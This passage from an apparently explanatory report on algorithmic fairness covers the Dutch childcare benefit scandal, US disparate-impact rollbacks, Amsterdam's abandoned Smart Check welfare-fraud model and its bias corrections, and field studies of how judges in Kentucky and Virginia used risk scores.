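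In other cases people have no effective way to challenge a decision. In the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help choose which applications for childcare benefit to check, and over the decade it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It often demanded a whole year's benefit back because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his whole cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

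Dutch citizenship was one of the model's inputs, so the scandal did involve discrimination. But even if the authority had removed that input and equalized the false positive rates, a wrongly flagged mother could still have received a bill for €30,000 with no explanation of what she had done wrong. A formal right of appeal is not enough either. Parents could object and go to court, but the authority withheld parts of their files, and until October 2019 the highest administrative court upheld its demands for full repayment.

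Narayanan finds that getting organizations to provide explanations and appeals has been much harder than getting them to reduce statistical disparities. Appeals need staff, and organizations buy these systems largely to cut staffing costs. He and a colleague have repeatedly seen vendors promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print that makes a human responsible for the final decision.

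The remaining cases involve conflicts of values that scholars cannot settle. In 2016, Amazon offered free same-day delivery in some neighborhoods, which it said it chose on grounds of cost and efficiency. A Bloomberg investigation found that these neighborhoods were home to a share of white residents more than double the share of black residents. There are several ways to judge this map:

- Black and white residents should be equally likely to live in the delivery area.
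- Amazon should treat two neighborhoods alike if they place similar numbers of orders and are equally far from a warehouse.
- Amazon should not leave out a neighborhood if it serves all the surrounding ones.

The map clearly fails the first test, might pass the second, and fails the third in Boston, where Amazon had left out the largely black neighborhood of Roxbury. Narayanan argues that scholars could find a definition to support almost any answer, and that the choice belongs to democratic politics, by which he means public debate as well as elections. Amazon's response supports him. Within weeks, after politicians complained, the company extended the service to Roxbury, the Bronx and the South Side of Chicago, although nobody had agreed on a metric. But sending out more vans costs a company much less than accepting more defaults would cost a bank.

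### What a wider view includes

Selbst and colleagues describe a "framing trap", which is the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. Their main example is how judges respond to a tool's output. Suppose a tool flags 30 of every 100 black defendants and 30 of every 100 white defendants, so its developer guarantees equal treatment. If judges jail 90% of the black defendants it flags and 60% of the white ones, they will jail 27 of every 100 black defendants and 18 of every 100 white defendants. The developer was right that the tool flags both groups equally, but that does little to ensure that judges jail them equally.

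Green also considers what happens before and after the judge's decision. He distinguishes formal equality, which means judging everyone by the same standard when the decision is made, from substantive equality, which means removing the social hierarchies that make people unequal beforehand. He thinks research on fairness metrics deals almost entirely with formal equality.

Green's best argument is about a perfect tool. If COMPAS had made no mistakes in Broward County, it would have flagged the 51% of black defendants and the 39% of white defendants who were later arrested, which would have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe. Judges who jailed everyone it flagged would still have jailed black defendants at a higher rate. Green attributes the higher risk among black defendants to past and present discrimination, not only to biased policing, so he thinks using even this tool would punish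 people for conditions unjustly imposed on them.

Green proposes reducing the difference in risk through better schools, welfare and housing. He also proposes that courts make a high score less harmful by jailing fewer people and offering support, such as help with housing, to those who need it. He notes that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending, though other things may have changed at the same time. Green calls this approach an escape from the impossibility of fairness. The theorem still holds, but wrongly flagging someone as high risk does much less harm if it leads to an unnecessary offer of help than if it leads to a month in jail.

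*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, by Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton, explains why just closing a gap between groups can be a mistake. Most fairness metrics measure how far groups are from how they would compare in an ideal world, without considering what caused the gap or who should fix it. A judge who refuses everyone parole has equal error rates for every group, but he wrongs each prisoner whose case he ignores.

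Fazelpour and Lipton also describe an experiment with applications to a computer science graduate program. The model could not use applicants' sex but had to admit men and women at equal rates. It did so by favoring applicants in fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction. This equalized the overall rates but made it harder for women to enter fields where they were scarcer, such as machine learning.

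Fazelpour and Lipton read the impossibility theorems as showing that one decision-maker cannot eliminate every disparity by changing its own predictions, not that fairness is impossible. But a metric does not determine how much of a disparity a lender should correct if schools, employers and police all contributed to it, so somebody has to decide.

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) considers harm for which no single person is to blame. She imagines Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company's arrival has driven up rents. Her landlord evicts her, and she applies for a loan. The company's lending algorithm satisfies a fairness metric and grants her the maximum amount, but she still can't afford a home and now has a debt she will struggle to repay. The philosopher Iris Marion Young called this kind of harm structural injustice, because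 it can arise even when most people follow the accepted rules.

Kasirzadeh follows Young in asking who can help change the situation, and assigns more responsibility to those with more power and privilege. That makes the company more responsible than one of its programmers, but leaves open whether the company should raise wages, build housing or pay higher taxes. The example shows only that a fair loan can be useless, since the same loan might let a tenant with a slightly higher income keep their home.

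### The value of a day in jail

An institution can also ask whether a decision does more good than harm. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson ask this about jailing people before trial to prevent crime. They start from the Supreme Court's position that, to justify detention, the government's interest in safety must outweigh the defendant's interest in liberty. They argue that the harm to the defendant counts in full because a court may not punish anyone before conviction.

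They asked people, for example, whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. According to The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, by the same two law professors, nearly a third of respondents had been incarcerated or had a loved one who had been. The median answers in that group were almost the same.

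A month in jail is therefore justified only if it prevents, on average, at least one serious assault. In a validation study of COMPAS, 2.5% of the defendants in the highest risk group were arrested for a violent offense within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest, and by the survey's measure, jailing them would do about 40 times as much harm as it prevented. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who should be jailed on these grounds. They leave aside the risk that a defendant will flee.

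The exact ratio is uncertain because many violent crimes never lead to an arrest, and some are much worse than an assault. But even if only a quarter of violent crimes led to an arrest, the court would still have to jail ten people to prevent one such crime. The conclusion depends more on whether people's answers to hypothetical questions reflect what they would really choose, and on whether an accused person's suffering should count as much as a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that many people feel it should count for less, and they suspect that courts act on that feeling.

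Voters may not accept the conclusion. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Americans Back Limiting Pretrial Detention, Expanding Release* (2018) reports that more than nine in ten Americans thought people charged with violent crimes should usually or always be jailed before trial. Yet 58% supported supervised release for those without a serious criminal history. One of the two surveys had people imagine being in jail themselves, while the other asked what should happen to somebody else. A legislature cannot determine from the statistics or the fairness metrics which answer should guide the law.

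### Disparate impact in 2025 and 2026

Solon Barocas, a leading scholar of algorithmic fairness, warned in 2017 that many of the field's corrections might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people saw them that way. Narayanan considers the warning prescient. Since then, the federal government has turned against the main legal basis for many of these corrections.

That basis is disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. American law distinguishes it from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. Green associates disparate treatment with formal equality and disparate impact, at least partly, with substantive equality.

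In December 2025, eight months after President Trump's order on disparate impact, the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. Other departments followed in 2026. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department did so in June. Ma's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports a similar change at the Education Department in July, which mainly affects complaints about school discipline. By October, the health department had issued its own final rule, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

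These rules mattered because the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private citizens could not sue under them, which left enforcement to the departments. The rules covered cases like the health algorithm, which did not use race and was not intended to harm black patients.

Employment law has changed less, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and workers can still sue. But the government now interprets the law more narrowly. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes a June opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office found the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. Under the opinion, background checks and aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related, and only irrational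 or arbitrary practices can be unlawful.

In the earlier example of an employer with two hiring models, the second was almost as accurate as the first and had a much smaller disparity between men and women. Under the new interpretation, the employer could probably keep the first model, so it has much less reason to switch, even though the models and their error rates haven't changed.

The EEOC itself has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* reports that the agency voted in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records. The agency has also proposed to stop requiring employers to report the demographics of their workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes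 Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Without those reports, the government would find it harder to detect disparities.

Supporters see these changes as a victory for fairness. O'Neil (2026), in *Trump Admin Strikes Against DEI on 'Disparate Impact'*, welcomed the June opinion as a blow against diversity programs. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, gave a similar reason for abandoning disparate-impact cases, arguing that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. This is an argument for formal equality, and a more accurate fairness metric would not refute it.

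The rollback shows that a technique for reducing disparities can lose much of its legal support without changing. It does not show that algorithmic fairness caused a backlash. Disparate impact dates from a 1971 Supreme Court case about high school diplomas and aptitude tests, and conservatives were attacking it long before anyone audited COMPAS.

### Differences from the wicked problem view

Narayanan agrees with Gosciak and colleagues that mathematics cannot choose between values, but they differ over how much of the trouble comes from that. Gosciak and colleagues think fairness problems are unsolvable, whereas two of Narayanan's three reasons describe failures with fairly clear remedies. A parent accused of fraud should be able to see her file and have an independent person reconsider the case. An employer should check that a hiring test predicts performance. These reforms are expensive,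 and the organizations that would pay for them resist, but it is not hard to describe them or to tell whether an organization has adopted them.

Green and Kasirzadeh also disagree with the wicked problem view of Rittel and Webber, who thought planners had no overriding theory for choosing between rival ideas of a good society. Green and Kasirzadeh base their theory of what is wrong on domination and oppression, and judge a reform by whether it reduces them.

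Anyone who wants substantive equality and also wants politics to decide faces a problem, because voters can elect a government that rejects substantive equality, as the events of 2025 and 2026 suggest. Narayanan replies that scholars should try to change public opinion and that avoiding this work was unwise. Some of his colleagues answer that marginalized people have already waited long enough. There is some historical support for their position, since the courts recognized disparate impact twenty years before Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act. But courts and agencies can also weaken a doctrine that depends on them, so reformers would eventually need public support.

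### Human discretion and algorithmic bureaucracies

Institutions were unfair before they used algorithms. Employers rejected résumés with black names, and New York's judges released about half of the defendants whom the bail study's model ranked as riskiest. If a court stops using risk scores, the same judges will decide alone. This is a serious objection to critics who want to remove algorithms, but Narayanan doesn't want to remove them. He accepts that officials can abuse their discretion, but argues that they need some because no rule covers every case.

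One of his examples is a Facebook moderator who saw a family photo in which everyone was white except one black child. The caption read "a home is not a home without a pet". The moderator could not persuade her manager to remove the post, because the picture and the words broke the rules only in combination. Discretion matters in court too. The Public Safety Assessment adds two points for a defendant who is 22, because young people are arrested more often. Judges often override such scores because they consider young people less to blame.

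That complicates the finding by Angelova and colleagues that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Their study measured how well judges predicted misconduct, so releasing a young defendant out of mercy could count as a mistake. The other 10% beat the algorithm even at prediction, apparently because they used information the algorithm did not have.

Narayanan therefore proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", public or private organizations in which people and software make decisions together. He compares them with traditional bureaucracies at three levels.

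| | Traditional bureaucracy | Algorithmic bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and values | Officials work them out while making policy | Someone has to state them explicitly |
| Policy | Broad categories, such as priority for families with children | A predictive model, written rules or both |
| Individual cases | Caseworkers use discretion | Caseworkers and software share the work |

The first row causes the most trouble because, as Lindblom observed, officials tend to discover their values by choosing between actual policies. If they cannot state a goal in advance, the programmers may choose whichever is easiest to compute. Narayanan thinks something similar happened with organ transplants. Hospitals once weighed several ideas of who deserved an organ, but allocation algorithms gave priority to total benefit, with little public debate. He suggests that officials set goals while they build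 and test a model, so they can see what each goal would mean for people.

He also wants researchers to compare the costs of whole systems. Suppose a city has $1 million for emergency grants of $1,000. With a simple rule, it can help 1,000 households, of which 600 are among the neediest. A predictive model would cost $250,000, leaving enough for 750 grants. If 76% of those went to the neediest households, the city would help only 570 of them. The model would be more accurate and might pass every bias audit, but the city would do better to spend the $250,000 on grants.

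## Whether a bias correction holds in use: Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam spent roughly €535,000 on a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate, and abandoned it in November 2023 after a pilot of a few months. The project, called Smart Check, is a good test of whether a bias correction still works when a model is used on real applicants, because the city measured the model's bias, corrected it, measured it again, and let outsiders see the results.

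The outsiders were reporters from MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. European data protection law barred the city from handing over individual records, so the reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the method and its weaknesses. The reporters had to trust the city's numbers, and when the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

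### What the city built

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. An investigation may delay the first payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

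City officials began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworker's initial review. They wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of which would find a real problem, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that officials cared less about catching fraudsters than about keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

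The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns how much each value of each input raises or lowers the score and adds up the contributions. An official can therefore see what produced a particular score, as a clerk can with the Public Safety Assessment's point tables. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and they avoided postcodes because a postcode can reveal a person's likely ethnic background.

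An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case deserved an investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the decision.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned only from people officials had already found suspicious. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city admitted the label was partly a matter of interpretation.

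### Choosing a metric

Lighthouse Reports published results for the first version of the model, broken down by citizenship.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

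Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last, because a flag against them was more often a mistake. ProPublica and Northpointe had disagreed over the kinds of measure in the third and fourth rows.

The city chose the second row, which it called the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a groundless investigation does harm, so each group should bear an equal part of it. They rejected the fourth row because they thought it was more about the model's efficiency than its effect on vulnerable people.

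Their reasoning is sensible, but a model can meet the city's standard and still be more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate than a Dutch one. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones had something worth investigating. If the model had met the standard by wrongly flagging 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged about 26% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and about 35% of the non-Dutch ones.

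Dutch law requires public bodies to give reasons, take care and act without prejudice. In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) examined these principles with the Amsterdam and Rotterdam models in mind and concluded that the principles apply but are too general to determine which inputs, type of model or fairness metric an authority should use.

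In May 2022 the city's analysts tried the model on applications from the previous year, and experts reinvestigated the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman.

The analysts then ran the same test on the caseworkers, which few organizations do. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

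This is surprising at first, because the model was trained on the caseworkers' own cases, but the way those cases were selected may explain it. If caseworkers send too many Dutch women to the investigators, many of those investigations will find nothing. A model trained on the results will then associate traits that Dutch women share with low risk and rate other people as higher risk, so its bias can be the reverse of the caseworkers' bias.

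### How reweighting works

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not remove the bias against migrants. They chose a standard correction called reweighting, which leaves the past cases as they are but makes some count for more than others during training.

Suppose a city has 1,000 past investigations, half of them of people with Western nationalities. Investigators found a problem in 200 of the Western cases and 300 of the non-Western ones. That is half of all the investigations, so if nationality made no difference, they would have found a problem in 250 cases in each group. In the usual version of the method, the analyst divides that expected number by the actual one to get the weight.

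| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, nothing found | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, nothing found | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether a case has a problem. An input that helped the model mainly because it was more common among non-Western applicants therefore loses most of its predictive value, while an input that predicts problems within both groups stays useful.

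The analysts need people's nationality only to train the model. After that, the model scores applicants without data on their nationality, and the correction stays the same even if new applicants differ from the past cases used for training.

After the correction, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in the test data. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city wrote in the register that, for almost every sensitive characteristic, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did.

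However, the city had corrected only for nationality, and men were still at a disadvantage. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap, which the city had not checked for. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, shown in the last row of the earlier table, also grew substantially. In Amsterdam, reducing one bias therefore increased others. Lighthouse Reports compares this to a game of whack-a-mole in which that always happens, but the impossibility proofs do not go that far. They rule out equality on every measure at once, but not improvement on two measures together.

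Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal averages can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of Western women and non-Western men, but 20% of Western men and non-Western women. If the four groups are the same size, it wrongly flags 15% of men, 15% of women, 15% of Western applicants and 15% of non-Western applicants. It passes both bias tests, yet non-Western women are twice as likely as non-Western men to face a groundless investigation. The city could test for that combination, but de Zwart argued that there would always be another, such as non-Western women in certain postcodes. Five yes-or-no characteristics divide 1,600 applicants into 32 groups of about 50 people each, too few to measure much.

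### The pilot

Smart Check began scoring live applications in 2023, in April according to the city's pages and in June according to Lighthouse Reports. By the end of the summer it had scored nearly 1,600.

The reporters found that the model failed on both of the city's main aims. It sent more people to the investigators than caseworkers had, although the city wanted to send fewer, and its flags were about as likely to be right as the caseworkers' were. The bias had also returned, in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

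The city's published summary, on its research site openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable. According to the summary, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance can't both be right. The reporters' account is better supported because it uses counts the city supplied, whereas the summary contains no figures. But the comparison with caseworkers is weak in both accounts. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first look during the pilot, so the city had no human decisions from the same months to compare with the model's.

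The city may be right to call the pilot's results on bias "inconclusive". Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large (22%), in either direction, in about 15% of such pilots. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, the gap would still be 22%, but chance would produce one at least that large in about 3% of pilots. With a pilot of this size, it is easier to show that a correction has not clearly worked than to show that the model is biased.

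Investigations rose because a threshold that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, compared with far fewer among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting could have overcorrected for nationality if the new applicants differed from the old ones. But it can't explain why the bias between men and women reversed, because men were still the disadvantaged sex when the city tested the reweighted model. The mix of applicants may have changed, or the investigators may have judged cases differently once their findings had consequences. Some of the reversal may have been chance.

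Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot, and the council agreed the following April. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. That was a stronger claim than his officials had made, but he and they agreed that the city had promised to prevent discrimination and could not show that it had.

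### The Participation Council's objection

The Participation Council, an official committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022, long before there were any results from live applications, the council recommended ending the experiment.

Some of the council's reasons concerned bias. The model used year of birth at the time, for example, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. The city removed age and several other variables in response. But the council also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that it was "disproportionate" to process everyone's personal data in this way to find them. No bias correction could have met that objection, because even an unbiased model would have processed the data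 of the other 97%.

The pilot weakened much of city officials' defense of the model, because the model sent more people to investigators without finding problems more reliably. The defense had been reasonable, since caseworkers already read every application, the model used information the city held anyway, and it looked for serious errors of any kind, not only fraud. If it had worked, investigators would have gone through fewer people's bank statements.

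Dutch discrimination law gives the council's argument more weight than the city's bias tests did. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, describes the Dutch counterpart to disparate impact, under which a practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group needs an objective justification. The aim must be legitimate, the means suitable and proportionate, and no less intrusive means may be available. A fairness metric can help show whether a group is at a disadvantage, but it cannot show that the practice is proportionate. Weerts concludes that metrics and technical corrections are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination.

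A Dutch court had already stopped SyRI on similar grounds. This national program combined data from many public bodies to find people likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. In 2020 the court in The Hague ruled, without needing to compare error rates, that the law behind it intruded too far on private life for the benefit it brought.

De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved of Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that everyone had been against it from the start, but that the council had also always considered the caseworkers' existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, and with the rule that recipients must document every change in their lives that could affect their eligibility.

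Elected politicians had even less influence. City council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, years after work began. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. In its official decision, the city said it did so because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The rules of the council's successor, the Advisory Council, bar people whose membership of the old council has ended (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

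### Another year of testing, or none

De Koning and others on the team did not think the results were a reason to abandon the model, and wanted perhaps twelve more months to improve it. They had some grounds for this, since one fault was a badly set threshold and the others appeared in a single short pilot. They could have retrained the model on a random sample of ordinary applications, which would have removed the mismatch with the training data. But the reweighted model had passed the city's bias test and beaten the caseworkers on accuracy before the pilot, and the reporters found that neither result held in live use. Another year might have produced a better model, but it would also have exposed more applicants to one that the city could not vouch for.

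Smart Check can also be seen as an experiment that ended as it should. The city defined failure in advance, found that the model had failed, and stopped after 1,600 applications. By contrast, the tax authority's pursuit of parents over childcare benefits had gone on for years. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, thinks that any solution will require trial and error, and that somebody has to bear the consequences of the errors.

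Amsterdam went back to the caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Chen asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city has postponed its promised report on human bias in the welfare process several times. If the aim was to treat applicants fairly, that report should matter more than the fate of the model, because the caseworkers are still making the decisions.

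De Zwart thinks the city did everything that advocates of responsible AI recommend, but in pursuit of "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that an authority can legitimately use data about past behavior to judge what a citizen will do next. Amnesty International (2023) had told Dutch politicians that it was almost impossible in practice to build algorithmic systems free of bias. A single failed pilot is weak evidence for such a general claim, and the caseworkers were also biased.

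His other argument, that the city could have used the same money and skill differently, is harder to dismiss. He asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply for it. If that model flagged someone wrongly, the person would get a letter offering help. IJmker similarly raised the option of hiring more staff to talk to people in person. Both questioned the problem formulation, which the city had settled in 2019, two years before it consulted the Participation Council. Kersing (2026) argues in *The Digital Welfare State* that such systems cannot be just unless citizens' experience shapes their design, use and evaluation, but in Amsterdam it changed only the list of inputs.

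### Rotterdam, Britain and France

Most welfare agencies have tested their models far less than Amsterdam did. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored people already on welfare and investigated those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports found that the scores drew on recipients' mental health history, relationships and languages. The reporters concluded that the system was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The city told them it had never tested for such bias.

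Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have spotted the bias before using the system by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. Rotterdam discontinued the system in 2023. That September, the city's executive denied that it was working on a new version (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), and a council motion of May 2024 referred to selection by machine learning as something from the past.

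Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, whose housing benefit algorithm is one of Hatipoğlu's examples, made a different choice from Amsterdam's. In 2024 it analysed another model, which screens requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, and found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department kept using the model and argued that this was reasonable and proportionate because an official always makes the final decision, a safeguard that Amsterdam also had but did not think was enough.

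France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk model for bias. By June 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities.

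## Whether changing a score or formula changes what happens to people

Amsterdam's pilot tested whether a corrected model stayed corrected on real applicants. Even if a correction holds, an official usually sees the score and then decides what to do. Narayanan writes that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes". The New York bail simulation could not test this claim because it assumed that judges would follow the model's recommendations. Field studies of judges and child welfare workers can test it, and most, though not all, support it.

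### Kentucky's bail recommendations

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk score and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason for setting it. The state was using an older risk-scoring tool, which it replaced with the Public Safety Assessment two years later.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare bail decisions before and after the law. Judges changed the bail they set, but the share of defendants who got out of jail rose only slightly, and that gain faded as judges went back to their old habits. White defendants benefited more than black defendants, which Stevenson attributed to judges in rural, mostly white counties changing their practice more than judges elsewhere. Within each county, the changes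 for black and white defendants were similar.

A statewide gap can open between the two groups even when no county treats them differently. Suppose that in each of two counties, 30% of defendants of each race avoid money bail before the law takes effect.

| | Mostly white county | Mixed county |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 900 | 500 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 500 |
| Avoid money bail before the law | 30% | 30% |
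| Avoid money bail after the law | 50% | 35% |

After the law, 625 of the 1,400 white defendants (45%) avoid money bail, compared with 225 of the 600 black defendants (38%). The two groups' rates were equal before the law and now differ by seven percentage points. An audit of the risk scores could not have found this gap, because the scores did not contribute to it.

Stevenson's comparison makes it hard to tell how much of the change to attribute to the risk assessment, because the law changed other things at the same time, such as when the police could issue a citation instead of making an arrest. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) isolates the effect of the recommendation that accompanied the score. Kentucky's judges had already been seeing risk scores before June 2011, but without any advice. The new law added a recommendation against money bail for defendants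 who scored below a cut-off, and no recommendation for those above it. If judges used the tool only for information, the recommendation should have made no difference, because it contained no new information about the defendant.

The recommendation made judges 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to release lower-risk defendants without money bail, an increase of about half. The same figures imply that judges still set money bail for most of these defendants. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended the release. The maker of the health-cost algorithm had defended it partly by saying that doctors would also consider other information, but Albright's result suggests that this defense is weaker than it sounds.

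Albright also found that black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, again mainly because judges who saw more black defendants responded less to it. A reasonable guess is that a recommendation offers less political cover in a racially mixed county. The study measures only whether judges set money bail, not how long anyone spent in jail.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

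Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. The state wanted to send fewer people convicted of nonviolent felonies to jail or prison, so its sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative punishment for those whose scores fell below a cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable reduction in incarceration or crime.

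The judges did take the scores into account. The 2019 working paper by Stevenson and Doleac, which has the same title and more detailed results, compares defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. These people are nearly identical except for the recommendation, so any sharp difference in their sentences is probably due to it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the people whom the guidelines recommended for an alternative punishment got one. Judges also gave longer sentences to people with high scores, which canceled out the reductions for people with low scores. Overall, about as many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison as before.

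That reshuffling should still have reduced crime if it put riskier people behind bars in place of safer ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and judges appeared to rely on the scores less as the years passed. They considered three explanations:

- Prison might make high-risk people more likely to reoffend afterward, which would cancel the benefit of locking them up. The data pointed the other way, for up to seven years after sentencing.
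- The tool might predict badly. Even the best model that Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, although it did sort many defendants into higher- and lower-risk groups.
- Judges might want something other than the lowest crime rate. This explanation has the most support, and the evidence for it concerns age.

Virginia's judges, like judges elsewhere, tended to be lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. After the state adopted the tool, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated and their sentences grew by 12%, both relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%. Judges therefore spared young defendants most of these increases, but they also gave up much of whatever reduction in crime the tool could have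 produced. People who think a 19-year-old deserves a second chance will see this as a proper use of discretion.

Black defendants had substantially higher scores than others, but Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps across the state. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. The racial gap did grow in the courts where judges responded most to the low-risk recommendation, partly because of the higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same score. A judge who follows only some of a tool's recommendations can add to the disparity already in the scores. The comparison between courts is not an experiment, and the most responsive judges may have differed from their colleagues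 in other ways.

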